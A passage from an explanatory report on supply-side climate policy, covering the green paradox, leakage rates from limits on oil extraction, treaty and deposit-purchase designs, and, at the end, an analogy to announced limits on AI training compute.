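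The difference in how the studies measure exposure probably matters more. A company that often discusses wind farms or storm damage counts as exposed in the ECB study, but not in the IMF study unless it also discusses regulation. The narrower measure would have been hard to use in the ECB study because it was often zero before 2015. Timing also matters. A large company that had talked about climate change for years might have cut investment by a third after 2015, while a smaller rival that ignored the subject cut it by half. In the ECB study, this counts as a relative increase for the large company. But if that company invested less than its size would predict in the years when its calls dwelt on carbon taxes, it would also add to the negative effect in the IMF study, so both results could be correct.

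What managers say about climate policy in the current year may result from an investment cut, if they blame the policy for a decision they made for other reasons. The ECB economists avoided this problem by measuring exposure before the Paris Agreement, but this meant they could not identify companies that became more exposed later.

The two studies are hardest to reconcile on Europe. Climate policy was stricter and more credible there, so any reaction should have been stronger. Bogmans and colleagues found the largest cuts among European companies. Adolfsen and colleagues found that the relative increase among exposed companies was about twice as large in Europe as in North America, although the difference was not statistically significant.

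A newer study relies on the policies themselves instead of what companies said about them. Le Lann (2026), in *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms*, combined data on the tightening of different policies with the locations of companies' oil and gas assets. The direction of the response varied with the policy:

- Companies with oil and gas assets in their home country sped up investment in extraction over the long run when that country increased its support for renewable energy.
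- European companies of this kind made large and lasting cuts when their governments strengthened commitments to phase out fossil fuel heating in buildings.
- International companies based in Europe and North America cut investment when carbon pricing became stricter, but the effect soon faded.

This pattern helps explain the earlier disagreement. A subsidy for renewables threatens future profits without ruling out any particular use of oil or gas, so owners may still gain by selling sooner. A commitment to remove gas boilers permanently removes a market, which makes new gas fields a poor investment. A study that combines all climate policies into one measure could find a positive or a negative effect, depending on which policies were most common in its sample.

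Uncertainty about policy seems to discourage production more consistently. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that when US climate policy became harder to predict, output and emissions fell across the economy while commodity prices rose. Companies more exposed to climate change cut investment more. Norman and Schlenker, by contrast, found that oil prices fell when a climate bill became more likely, so unpredictable policy may have a different effect from the announcement of a definite limit.

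### Early extraction against early divestment

The price and investment results could both hold, but over different periods. Owners can sell stored oil and use spare capacity within weeks, but cuts in investment take years to reduce output, and the oil futures in the Waxman-Markey study extended only two years ahead. An announcement could therefore make oil cheaper at first and scarcer later. Which effect matters more for the climate depends on their sizes over several decades, and only simulations have covered a period that long so far.

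Nico Bauer and colleagues (2018) used two models of the world's energy system to simulate carbon taxes that governments announce in advance. According to Adolfsen and colleagues, the results showed that expecting the tax lowered emissions before it began in a wide range of cases. This was partly because investors who expect a carbon tax will not build coal power stations that could soon become uncompetitive, so demand for coal falls early. The rush to extract came straight after the announcement, while divestment grew stronger as the starting date approached. The rush mattered more when the policy was weak and more than ten years away.

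Bogmans and colleagues object that such large models are hard to analyse, and that the results depend on numbers that were chosen rather than estimated from data. In their own simple model of the green paradox, a longer delay makes the rush worse only up to a point. After that, owners have so much time to sell that a further delay gives them less reason to hurry.

*End Of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) models a long decline in oil demand and compares producers who anticipate it with producers who do not. Those who anticipate the decline initially invest 2.0% less, before demand has changed. Over the long run, anticipation reduces total oil production by a further 4.8%. Anticipation substantially increases total extraction only if investments pay off quickly and producers discount the future at rates as low as the interest on US Treasury bills. Such low discount rates seem unlikely in an industry with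 so much political and geological risk. Quick returns are more plausible for a single onshore well than for an offshore platform, which is a much longer commitment.

Norman and Schlenker do not think this model conflicts with their findings, because it also predicts a short-term fall in the price. But they point out that the model's long-term result depends on demand falling almost to zero over about 75 years. If 15% of demand remains, perhaps for aviation fuel and plastics, producers eventually extract nearly all the oil. The case for a lasting divestment effect therefore depends on how likely oil is to lose nearly all its markets.

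### How large is the rush?

Prices provide fairly good evidence of some hurry, but the amount of fuel involved seems small. If announcing a limit raised world oil consumption by 2% (Norman and Schlenker's later estimate for Waxman-Markey) for ten years, the extra oil would equal a fifth of one year's consumption. World reserves are roughly 50 times annual consumption, so the rush would use up about 0.4% of them. A limit would still reduce total emissions if it kept more than that in the ground permanently, but it might not if owners waited and sold the same oil after the limit stopped binding.

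This calculation could understate the danger, because Waxman-Markey was one country's bill and bettors never gave it much more than an even chance. A worldwide limit that everyone believed in would threaten much more of the owners' income, and they might cut prices further. It would also give companies a stronger reason to cancel new projects. Schneider, in *Climate policy, resource owners' anticipations and the green paradox*, reviewed the conflicting studies and judged that the effects of anticipation are too large to ignore but that economists tend to overestimate them. That seems about right for the rush to extract. Researchers still disagree about whether anticipation raises or lowers investment, and no one has yet tested the models that predict divestment against decades of real production.

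No study has observed how fossil fuel producers act before a binding treaty limits production, because no such treaty exists. The main tests concern policies to reduce demand or emissions, such as the Waxman-Markey bill, which failed, and the Paris Agreement, which let each country set its own target. Economists have also studied how oil companies respond to production taxes, including 84 tax reforms, but a company can pay a tax and keep increasing production, whereas a cap would prevent that.

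A production treaty might also affect storage differently. When traders expect demand to fall, they have a reason to empty their tanks, as they seem to have done in 2009 and 2010. If they expected a cap on extraction, they would expect prices to rise and have a reason to fill their tanks. Producers might still pump faster before the cap began, but some of the extra oil would go into storage, and the price might hardly fall. Economists who looked only at prices could then miss the rush, so they would need to track extraction and storage from the day governments announced the treaty.

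## When some producers cut output, how much do others replace?

When a limit on extraction takes effect, producers it doesn't cover may replace part of the lost output. The share they replace is called the leakage rate, and nobody can observe it directly. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, point out that if a well in New Mexico closes, nobody can trace the half barrel that someone else, perhaps on another continent, pumps as a result. Economists instead calculate leakage from how producers and buyers react to prices, and they disagree mainly about how strong those reactions are.

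### How a cut raises the price

Suppose the world produces and burns 100 million barrels of oil a day, and one small producer permanently stops selling 1 million of them. At the old price, buyers want 1 million barrels more than producers offer, so the price rises until the gap closes. Part of the gap closes because the higher price makes more wells profitable, and the rest closes because buyers use less oil, for instance by driving less or replacing a petrol car with an electric one.

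How much each side contributes depends on its elasticity. Suppose that when the price rises by 1%, producers supply 0.6% more and buyers use 0.4% less. A price rise of 1% then closes the whole gap, because other producers add about 600,000 barrels and buyers give up 400,000. Others have replaced 60% of the cut. For any producer that is small compared with the world market, the formula is

leakage rate = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|).

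The bars mean that the minus sign of the demand elasticity is ignored. In the example, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

Leakage depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If both were a tenth as large, the price would rise by about 10% instead of 1%, but other producers would still replace 60% of the cut. If producers and buyers react equally strongly to the price, leakage is 50%. It reaches 100% only if buyers do not react to the price at all, or if other producers would supply any extra amount at the old price.

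The formula also implies that closing a single oil field reduces world consumption, contrary to the common argument that one field is too small to affect it. In the same example, closing a field that produces 10,000 barrels a day raises the price by 0.01%, which is less than a cent on a $65 barrel. No driver would notice, but the price rises for every buyer in the world, and their tiny reactions together reduce consumption by 4,000 barrels a day.

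A large coalition faces less leakage than a small producer, because its own members cannot respond to the higher price. *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022), a Canadian policy brief, gives a version of the formula that weights each region's supply elasticity by its share of the market. If members of a coalition keep strictly to a cap, their elasticity is zero. With half of world supply under the cap, a 1% rise in price brings forth only half as much extra oil as before, so

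leakage rate = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 43%.

If the coalition held 90% of supply, leakage would be 13%. But the same cut raises the price more when the coalition is larger, because buyers must absorb more of it. With half of supply under the cap, removing 1% of the world's oil raises the price by about 1.4% instead of 1%.

### From barrels to emissions

Leakage in emissions can differ from leakage in barrels, because some oil takes much more energy to extract and refine. Suppose the oil that a producer stops selling is 20% more polluting than the oil that replaces it, so a removed barrel would have caused 1.2 units of emissions and a replacement barrel causes 1. With 60% leakage, removing a barrel avoids 1.2 units, but the replacement oil adds 0.6, so the net saving is half of the removed oil's emissions. If the replacement oil is instead 20% more polluting than the removed oil,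 the saving drops to 28%.

Most real differences between fields are about this size. Prest and colleagues used data on 586 oil and gas fields, which represent two-thirds of world supply. An average barrel causes greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide, from the well to the exhaust pipe. The average is 650 kilograms for Canadian oil sands and 480 for European fields. About three-quarters of emissions come from using the finished product, mainly burning it, and those emissions hardly vary from field to field.

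The comparison also depends on the period over which one counts warming, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within decades. Oil from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico is about average over 100 years but almost as polluting as oil sands over 20, because its wells leak so much methane.

Replacement oil may be dirtier than average, because a higher price mainly brings in fields that were barely worth operating. Benini, Dotti and El-Houjeiri (2023) examined the 13 least profitable fields, which produce about 1% of the world's oil. Extracting a barrel there causes 115 kilograms of emissions, compared with a world average of 54. If all replacement oil came from such fields, its lifetime emissions would be about 12% higher than average. At a leakage rate of 57%, closing an average field would then avoid 36% of the emissions from its oil, rather than 43%. That difference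 is noticeable, but a 20-point error in the leakage rate would matter more.

Buyers who give up oil may also switch to another fuel. If they burn more coal or gas, part of the emissions saving is lost. Switching to electric cars reduces the saving much less. Prest and colleagues estimate that driving an electric car causes a quarter to a third of the emissions per mile of driving a petrol car, depending on how much coal and gas the power stations burn.

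### Estimates for oil

Prest and colleagues began with earlier studies of how oil producers and buyers react to prices in the long run. They collected 21 usable estimates of the demand elasticity, from −0.12 to −0.53 with an average of −0.33, and nine of the supply elasticity, from 0.25 to 0.55 with an average of 0.42. The two averages give a leakage rate of 56%. Other pairings of the estimates give rates from 32% to 82%.

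To allow for this uncertainty, they ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the calculation many times with a randomly chosen supply elasticity, demand elasticity, field to close and field to replace it. Average leakage was 57%, and closing a field typically saved 40–50% of its emissions. For an average barrel, the saving was 220 kilograms out of 520, with a 95% range of 30 to 450. For oil sands, it was 350 kilograms out of 650 if average oil replaced them and 280 if other oil sands did.

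Emissions fell in 98.7% of the 1.53 million runs. This is the share of combinations of published elasticities and existing fields for which the formula gives a reduction, not the probability that a real policy would work. If the published elasticities share an error, it affects every run.

In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) estimated the supply response from how oil companies reacted to tax changes. They studied 84 reforms of production taxes between 2000 and 2019 (54 increases and 30 cuts). A production tax takes a share of a company's output or revenue, whatever its costs. Many of the companies operate in several countries, so the researchers could compare a company's activity where the tax changed with its activity elsewhere in the same year.

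A tax increase of one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by 2.6% and the amount of oil discovered by 4.3%. It had no measurable effect on production from existing conventional wells, which companies tend to run at whatever rate the geology allows, but production from unconventional deposits such as shale fell by about 6%. The study found no sign of a rush to extract just before the reforms, although a tax reform may come with much less warning than a climate treaty.

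Companies also showed no sign of moving their exploration from the country with the higher tax to other countries. Leakage could still have occurred, because it works through the world oil price. Changes in that price affect a company's operations everywhere, so the comparison cancels them out.

To estimate leakage, Ahlvik and colleagues put the measured responses into a model of 26,740 oil fields and simulated the years 2020 to 2100. They added a surcharge of 20 percentage points to existing production taxes and tried two demand elasticities, −0.2 and −0.5. If every country adopted the surcharge, emissions from oil would fall by 5–7% in the first five years and 9–20% by the end of the century.

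In a second simulation, only the OECD countries, a mostly rich group that produces 30% of the world's oil, adopt the surcharge. Over the whole period, other countries replace 47–73% of the OECD's cut, with the lower figure at the higher demand elasticity. World emissions still fall by about two-thirds as much as under the global surcharge. This fall is large relative to the OECD's share of production because the oil price rises less when only the OECD acts, so the surcharge causes OECD producers to cut more deeply than they would under the global surcharge.

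Earlier studies found similar rates using different methods. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) models a cut by Norway, which pumps about 2% of the world's oil. In the model, other producers replace 51–55% of the cut. Buyers' switch to coal and gas cancels another 9–10%, and differences in extraction emissions cancel a further one or two points. The net saving is 35–38% of the emissions from the oil that Norway leaves in the ground.

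The Stockholm Environment Institute studied a proposal to end new fossil fuel leases on US federal land. Peter Erickson, a co-author of the study, told DeSmog that each barrel left undeveloped would lower world oil consumption by about half a barrel. The Canadian brief suggests a range of 30–65% for individual projects.

| Study | Who cuts | Method | Share others replace | Emissions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
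| Prest and colleagues | Any single field | Random draws from published elasticities | 57% on average | 40–50% |
| Ahlvik and colleagues, first five years | OECD | Field model based on 84 tax reforms | 16–37% | 63–84% |
| Ahlvik and colleagues, 2020–2100 | OECD | Same | 47–73% | 27–53% |
| Fæhn and colleagues | Norway | Model of oil, coal and gas markets | 51–55% | 35–38% |
| Stockholm Environment Institute | US federal land | Supply and demand model | About 50% | About 50%, before any switch to other fuels |
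| *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* | Individual projects | Review of published elasticities | 30–65% | Depends on the field |

Most of these studies draw on the same small pool of research on elasticities, so their agreement around 50–60% is weaker evidence than it looks. Ahlvik and colleagues provide the most independent evidence on supply, but they too took their demand elasticities from earlier work.

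### Why the estimates differ

Estimates vary most with the time horizon. In Ahlvik and colleagues' model, only unconventional wells can respond in the first five years, and most of those are in the OECD, so producers elsewhere initially replace 16–37% of the cut. Over the following decades, the higher price leads them to find and develop new fields, so leakage rises to 41–70% by 2050 and 58–82% by 2100. The later figures are more relevant to a permanent limit because total emissions over many decades matter most for the climate.

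The late figures may be too high. The model lets producers adjust over 80 years but keeps the demand curve fixed, although buyers would have just as long to find substitutes for oil. If buyers in 2100 were twice as responsive to price as the model's more optimistic case assumes, leakage under the simple formula would be roughly 40% instead of 58%. The model also leaves out the depletion of cheap oil, which would make it harder for other countries to keep expanding output. But leakage could also be higher than estimated, because companies may have regarded the tax reforms as temporary and might respond more strongly to a lasting price rise.

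The green paradox builds on Hotelling's model, in which every owner eventually extracts all of a fixed stock. In that model, a higher price can change when other producers sell their oil, but not how much they sell in total. Prest and colleagues point out that long-run leakage would then be zero, although other producers would still sell more in the near term. They consider this unrealistic, because some oil will probably stay in the ground for good. Still, the green paradox and leakage objections are hard to combine in their strongest forms, because the more certain it is that outsiders will extract all their oil anyway, the less extra oil a coalition's permanent cut can lead them to extract.

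OPEC, the cartel of major oil exporters, is another source of disagreement. Fæhn and colleagues assumed in their main case that it adjusts production to maximise its income, which leads it to replace slightly more of Norway's cut than competitive companies would. They also tried other assumptions:

- If OPEC keeps its production fixed, the net saving in emissions rises from 35% to 49%.
- If OPEC keeps the oil price fixed, it has to replace every missing barrel, and the saving falls to almost nothing.

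Some estimates differ because researchers use the same evidence in different ways. Many studies measure how drivers react to the price of petrol, but crude oil makes up only about half of that price. If crude becomes 10% more expensive, petrol goes up by about 5%, so the elasticity for crude is about half as large. Prest and colleagues corrected for this, but the Canadian brief did not do so in its example of a North Dakota oil field. It used a demand elasticity of −0.8 and got leakage of about 30%. Halving that elasticity would raise the result to about 50%.

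The brief's example for the Alberta oil sands gives an even lower rate, 23%, but the lowest estimates are among the least reliable. The example assumes a supply elasticity of only 0.15 for the rest of the world, which is typical of studies that look at a few months, while the brief recommends long-run elasticities for a permanent cut. Prest and colleagues' long-run average of 0.42 would bring leakage to about 45%. The brief also cites another study that found 65% for the oil sands.

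Leakage also depends on the price of oil. The brief quotes supply elasticities from a commercial model of the world's oil fields, which fall from 0.80 at $60 a barrel to 0.46 at $70 and 0.13 at around $100. Combined with a demand elasticity of −0.33, these give leakage rates of 71%, 58% and 28%. At $60, many fields are just short of being profitable, so a small price rise adds a lot of supply. At $100, companies are already developing most of what they can. A limit adopted when oil is cheap may therefore leak much more than one adopted when it is expensive.

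All of these rates are for oil and do not carry over to other fuels. Oil trades on a world market, while much natural gas travels by pipeline and has regional prices. Gas also competes with coal, which emits more carbon. Fæhn and colleagues left Norwegian gas out of their analysis because they could not tell whether producing less of it would lower or raise world emissions. The Stockholm Environment Institute's study of federal leasing, which included coal and gas as well as oil, found that other fossil fuels could offset most of the cut if the United States and other countries did little else about climate change. The net reduction in emissions in 2030 might be as small as 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a ten-thousandth of the world total.

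### Could others replace almost everything?

Some critics hold that limits on extraction achieve almost nothing, because other producers will replace nearly every barrel. In 2016, for example, the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management assumed that emissions from using oil would be roughly the same with or without new offshore leases that it expected to yield more than 8 billion barrels.

Erickson (2016), in *U.S. again overlooks top CO2 impact of expanding oil supply*, showed that the bureau's own numbers contradicted this. In the bureau's analysis, the new oil mostly replaced 7.5 billion barrels of imports, but the bureau ignored what would happen to those barrels. Foreign producers would offer them to other buyers, which would lower the price and raise consumption abroad. The bureau's model used a supply elasticity of 0.45 and a demand elasticity of −0.4 for the rest of the world. Those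 figures imply leakage of 53%, so nearly half of the 7.5 billion barrels would add to world consumption.

For other producers to replace 90% of a cut, they must respond nine times as strongly to price as buyers do. With the average demand elasticity of −0.33, the supply elasticity would have to be about 3, more than five times the highest of the nine estimates that Prest and colleagues collected.

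Leakage would be higher if buyers respond less to price than the average suggests. Prest and colleagues discarded two estimates of demand elasticity, −0.04 and −0.05, as implausibly small. Combined with the average supply elasticity, these would give leakage of around 90%. They also discarded an estimate of −1.21 as implausibly large, which would give leakage of 26%. Putting all three back moves the average demand elasticity only to −0.35. Studies that find very unresponsive buyers may also find equally unresponsive producers. Fæhn and colleagues cite one that put both long-run elasticities at about 0.01, which implies leakage of 50%.

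A better argument starts from exploration, which responds much more to price than the oil supply does, because existing fields provide most oil for decades and companies do not develop every discovery. Ahlvik and colleagues found that a 1% rise in the after-tax price increases exploration spending by about 2%. If the whole oil supply responded that strongly, leakage would be 86% with average demand. When their model accounted for existing fields and undeveloped discoveries, leakage reached 82% only in 2100, and only with the lower demand elasticity.

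OPEC could also replace the whole cut if it defended a fixed price. It could easily do so for a small cut, such as the roughly 60,000 barrels a day that Fæhn and colleagues recommended for Norway. Replacing a large coalition's cut would be harder. In Ahlvik and colleagues' simulation, the OECD produces almost 14 million barrels a day less by 2050. To keep the price from rising, OPEC would have to build a great deal of new capacity and give up the extra income from a higher price. The fall in oil prices after 2014 suggests that OPEC cannot hold a price indefinitely.

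Near-full replacement therefore seems unlikely as a general rule, but leakage could still be high enough for critics to make a serious case. Fæhn and colleagues calculate that if supply is twice as elastic as demand, Norway's cut saves only 20% of the emissions in the oil it gives up, after accounting for buyers' switch to coal and gas. Each tonne saved then costs Norway five times as much as it would without leakage.

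Ahlvik and colleagues' results suggest that a large coalition faces a much smaller penalty. They calculated that a tonne of carbon dioxide must do $72–84 of damage for the surcharge to be worth its cost to the world as a whole if all countries take part, and $88–124 if only the OECD does.

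## Which designs reduce the hurry and the replacement for fossil fuels?

Policies to reduce fuel use leak too, because they lower the world price, which leads buyers elsewhere to use more. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, points out that analysts worry about this much less than about leakage from limits on extraction. Studies of oil leasing on US federal land often account for extra production elsewhere, while studies of fuel economy standards typically ignore extra consumption elsewhere.

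Leakage from policies on use can still be large. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) reports that most estimates lie between 5% and 25%. One study that let companies open and close in response to the policy found leakage of up to 130%, which would mean the policy raised world emissions.

### Cutting supply and demand together

Suppose again that a 1% rise in price makes producers supply 0.6% more and buyers use 0.4% less. A coalition that is small compared with the world market can cut supply by 100 units, cut demand by 100 units, or do both.

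| Coalition's cut | World price | Others' production | Others' use | World use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of supply | Rises | +60 | −40 | −40 |
| 100 units of demand | Falls | −60 | +40 | −60 |
| Both | No change | 0 | 0 | −100 |

When the coalition cuts supply and demand by the same amount, the price does not move and nothing leaks. In this example the effects of the two policies just add together, because the coalition has made two cuts instead of one, although Prest calls the policies complements. The main advantage of combining them is lower cost, because each further barrel usually costs more to give up than the last. A coalition that wants world use to fall by 60 units will often find it cheaper to cut supply and demand by 60 each than to cut demand alone by 100.

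In Resources for the Future's *For Policies That Target Oil Demand and Supply*, Prest says that demand and supply policies must be equally ambitious, because an unbalanced approach causes leakage. That is true if the goal is to eliminate leakage, but the cheapest mix may allow some. The economist Michael Hoel showed in 1994 that a coalition should tax both use and extraction, with the two taxes adding up to the climate damage and the split depending on how outsiders respond. With the elasticities above and damage of $100 a tonne, it would tax use at $60 and extraction at $40, because cuts in use leak less. This assumes that the coalition does not try to move the oil price in its own favour. For Norway, Prest cites an estimate by Fæhn and colleagues that the best mix is about two-thirds supply policy and one-third demand policy.

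The same arithmetic weakens the argument that limits on extraction are pointless. In the simple model, the leakage rates for supply cuts and demand cuts add up to 100%, so if supply cuts leak almost completely because buyers ignore the price, demand cuts hardly leak.

Joint cuts to demand and supply also discourage early selling, but only by producers outside the coalition. A demand cut announced for 2035 gives these producers a reason to sell sooner, and a matching supply cut removes that reason. Producers in member countries can still rush to sell before their supply limit begins.

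Matching cuts in supply to cuts in demand is difficult. A fuel economy standard affects only new cars, and a halt to leasing affects only fields that companies would have developed years later, so the two cuts may not match for a decade. Governments also get little credit for cutting supply. Emissions accounts record fuel where people burn it, so a country that closes wells gets no credit for the fall in consumption abroad.

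### Buying deposits and leaving them alone

Harstad proposed that a coalition buy the foreign deposits whose output would otherwise offset its own cuts, and leave them in the ground. It would need to buy only the deposits that are barely worth extracting. Suppose oil will sell for $70 a barrel once the policy is in place, and burning a barrel does $20 of damage to the coalition. A field with extraction costs of $65 a barrel would earn its owner $5 a barrel. The coalition would pay up to $20 a barrel to keep it closed, so both sides would gain from any price between $5 and $20. A field with extraction costs of $20 would earn $50 a barrel, which is more than the coalition would pay.

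The coalition therefore buys every outside deposit that costs between $50 and $70 a barrel to extract. Some of these are unprofitable today and would open only because the policy raises the price. Outsiders keep the cheaper fields, which they would exploit anyway, and the fields that cost more than $70 a barrel. They would not open any new fields if the price rose slightly, so their supply elasticity and the leakage rate are both zero. The coalition can then reduce its own extraction without outsiders replacing it, and does not need to restrict fuel use as well. Fuel costs the same inside and outside the coalition, so factories have no reason to move.

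Harstad proved that trade in deposits leads to the best outcome for the world, even though some countries never join the coalition. The full result requires that the coalition end up neither importing nor exporting fuel, since otherwise it would want to push the price up or down for its own benefit. That is unlikely, but the central idea does not depend on it. Outsiders cannot replace a cut if they have no marginal fields left.

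Buying and permanently closing the deposits that cost the most to extract also avoids the green paradox. Hoel (2013), in *Supply Side Climate Policy and the Green Paradox*, found that this does not speed up extraction, because it makes the remaining fuel scarcer and more valuable to keep. Removing low-cost reserves could backfire, because producers would move on sooner to sources such as oil sands, which take more energy to extract. Hoel could not rule out a rise in both early and total emissions in that case. Compensation also helps, because an owner who expects a fair price for leaving oil in the ground has no reason to rush it to market.

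Retiring oil fields would be expensive. A field that produces a million barrels a day for 30 years yields about 11 billion barrels. At $5 to $20 a barrel, retiring that much oil would cost $55–220 billion before discounting. The price depends heavily on who can set the terms. In Harstad's simplest example, a seller who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets twice as much as one who has to accept the coalition's offer.

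Until the coalition owns nearly all the marginal fields, the remaining owners can open theirs when the price rises, so the first purchases cause leakage, as any other cut in supply would. Owners also have a reason to hold out, because those who refuse to sell benefit from the higher price that results when others sell. Harstad's model avoids this problem by assuming that countries keep trading until no mutually profitable deal remains.

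Paying outsiders can make joining the coalition less attractive. In a version of the model with identical countries, three join if deposits cannot be traded, but only two join if members must compensate whole countries, including consumers who will pay more for fuel. If members must pay only the owners of deposits, the price of a deposit is lower, and every country may join if demand for fuel responds weakly to price compared with supply. Harstad also warns that countries might search for new deposits just to sell them to the coalition.

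After the coalition buys a deposit, a future government of the selling country could nationalise it and extract the fuel. Harstad suggests that the coalition could instead lease deposits and pay each year for another year of conservation. But his later paper, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016), is pessimistic about both sales and leases. An owner is willing to conserve as long as a payment seems likely, but while the owner conserves, the buyer has no reason to pay. If each waits for the other, the owner may eventually give up and extract the fuel.

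Ecuador's experience fits this theory. Under its Yasuní-ITT plan, Ecuador asked foreign donors for money in return for leaving oil in the ground under a rainforest. Harstad said in Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change* (2012) that his results had strengthened his belief in such projects. In 2013 Ecuador abandoned the plan because donors had paid only a tiny fraction of what it wanted. Smaller conservation deals have gone through. Harstad gives the example of a 1987 deal in which two American organisations paid $100,000 to take over $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt, and Bolivia agreed in return to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland. Oil deposits are worth far more to their owners, so the Bolivian deal is weak evidence of whether a coalition could afford them.

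### A treaty that not every producer joins

*The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues, 2019) argues for a treaty among fossil fuel producers to accompany the Paris Agreement, which mainly limits emissions from use. Rich producers would first stop exploring in places such as the Arctic, then invite others to leave some deposits untouched and cap yearly extraction from the rest. The treaty would not need every producer to join, because even a partial cut in supply raises fuel prices for outsiders, who then use less.

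If investors expect the higher price to last, they also have more reason to develop clean alternatives, and cheaper alternatives make it easier for every country to cut emissions later. By contrast, a policy that only reduces demand makes fossil fuel cheaper in countries without climate policy, which discourages them from switching. Asheim and colleagues suggest that expectations can become self-fulfilling in either direction, since investors who expect weak climate policy will develop less technology, which will then make strong policy too expensive.

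They did not estimate how much extra research a treaty would produce. A simulation by Ahlvik and colleagues gives some idea of the incentive. In it, a tax on OECD oil production raises the price of a barrel by $7–11 at first and by $14–16 towards the end of the century, from a starting point of $65. The higher price would give anything that competes with oil a substantial and lasting advantage. It would also reward producers outside the OECD for drilling, which is why so much of the OECD's cut leaks in the same simulation. New technology would therefore reduce the harm from leakage without removing its cause, the higher oil price.

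Asheim and colleagues also describe the treaty as insurance. If the Paris Agreement succeeds, demand for fuel will be low and many of the closed deposits would have been unprofitable anyway, so the treaty will cost producers little. If the agreement fails, the treaty will cost them more in lost profits, but it will also keep carbon in the ground that would otherwise be extracted.

Producers might even support such a treaty. If governments give extraction permits away for free, companies lose some of their deposits but sell the rest at a higher price, much as OPEC members do when they restrict output together. This depends heavily on the permits being free. Under Ahlvik and colleagues' tax, OECD producers lose money while producers elsewhere gain, so an oil exporter would do better to stay out.

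Asheim and colleagues concede that their treaty does not solve this free-rider problem. Adding limits on fuel use may help keep members from leaving. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad, 2026) shows that a treaty that only limits use makes fuel cheap, which tempts members to quit and buy more. By the same logic, a treaty that only limits extraction tempts members to quit and sell more. The most robust treaty in the paper's model balances limits on use and extraction.

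### When the limits begin

An announced cut in supply gives producers outside the coalition a reason to save their oil for later, when they expect it to be scarcer, whereas an announced cut in demand gives them a reason to sell sooner. *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* (Hagem and Storrøsten, 2019) found that a coalition that credibly announces future limits on its own production delays emissions in the rest of the world. But the coalition's own producers still have a reason to extract more before the limits start.

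In the two-period example, with 100 units of fuel that cost nothing to extract, suppose a coalition owns 40 units and would have sold 20 in each period, while outsiders own the other 60. If the coalition announces that it will sell nothing in the second period, and no limit applies before then, it sells all 40 units in the first. Outsiders respond by saving more of their fuel for the second period, so total sales are the same as without the announcement, at 55.6 units in the first period and 44.4 in the second.

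Suppose the coalition also caps its members at 20 units in the first period. Twenty units stay in the ground, and outsiders still have a reason to wait for the higher future price, so total sales in the first period fall from 55.6 units to 46.7. A cap that binds immediately prevents the hurry even if it only holds production at its current level, so a government can freeze output first and negotiate deeper cuts later. The example has no long-run leakage because outsiders eventually sell all their fuel in every case. If higher prices led them to open new fields, an immediate cap would not stop them.

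Taxes on extraction follow the same principle, so Harstad's coalition would tax extraction from the start and keep the present value of the tax constant. *The supply-side climate policy of decreasing fossil fuel tax profiles* (Day and Day, 2022) shows that even a falling tax on producers' income can lead to a green paradox if governments subsidise the development of new reserves, although in theory a falling tax should be safer than one with a constant present value. A government that wants to slow extraction should probably end those subsidies first.

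A government could also stop new exploration or development but leave existing fields alone, much as a ban on larger AI training runs could leave existing models in use. This targets the decisions that companies can most easily change, since the tax reforms that Ahlvik and colleagues studied affected exploration but not output from existing conventional wells. Owners of existing fields would also have less reason to hurry, because they would face less competition from new fields later. Companies might still rush to obtain licences before a ban, so a government would do better to stop issuing them on the day it announces the policy.

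A ban on new fields works slowly because existing fields can keep producing for decades. It also doesn't stop companies in other countries from finding new oil to replace what the ban leaves undiscovered. Denmark, Ireland, Spain, France and Costa Rica are among the countries that have curbed or banned new exploration licences, but none of them is a major oil producer.

Bans are also easy to reverse. New Zealand stopped issuing offshore exploration permits in 2018, and a later government repealed the ban in 2025. Later governments can also change a production cap that starts in 2040, just as they can change a carbon tax schedule. If owners doubt that the cap will take effect, they will not hurry much, but outsiders will have little reason to save their oil and investors will have little reason to develop alternatives.

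## Would an announced AI limit make developers train sooner?

Like an oil owner, a developer that expects a limit on training can act before the limit starts or wait and perhaps lose the chance. Most of the conditions that make oil owners rush to extract are weaker or missing in AI. But the progress developers make in a rush lasts, so a rush could do more harm where it does happen.

### Chip time does not keep

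Chip time is lost if nobody uses it, whereas oil that a company leaves in the ground this year is still there next year. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep their chips busy whether or not they expect a limit. Unlike oil companies with spare pumping capacity, they have few idle chips they could use to speed up training before a limit takes effect.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, give an example of how an AI company might divide its compute. The company spends 64% on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers, while 7% stands idle. Putting every idle chip to work on capabilities would increase its capabilities compute by only 11%, and some of that idle time is probably unavoidable because chips fail and need maintenance. If the company also stopped serving customers,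 the increase would be 41%. Over six months, that would add about two and a half months' worth of capabilities compute, but the company would have no revenue from customers.

A developer has to buy or rent more chips to hurry more than this, and rivals that expect the same limit will want them too, which raises the price of chips. Hurrying therefore becomes less profitable as more developers do it. The same happens with oil, because companies that rush to extract it lower the price they can sell it for.

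However, developers can store some of what they need. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project considers a pause during which companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers. One drawback it lists is that companies might generate training data early and store it. They could also save up ideas for better training methods. These stores would be most useful once the pause ended.

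### No fixed stock of progress

Hotelling's rule does not apply directly to AI, because there is no fixed stock of progress to use up and so developers have no scarcity rent to lose. Training a model this year usually makes the next one easier to build. Developers can save money by waiting, because the same model will cost less to train once methods improve, but they also have reason to hurry because a competitor may build it first.

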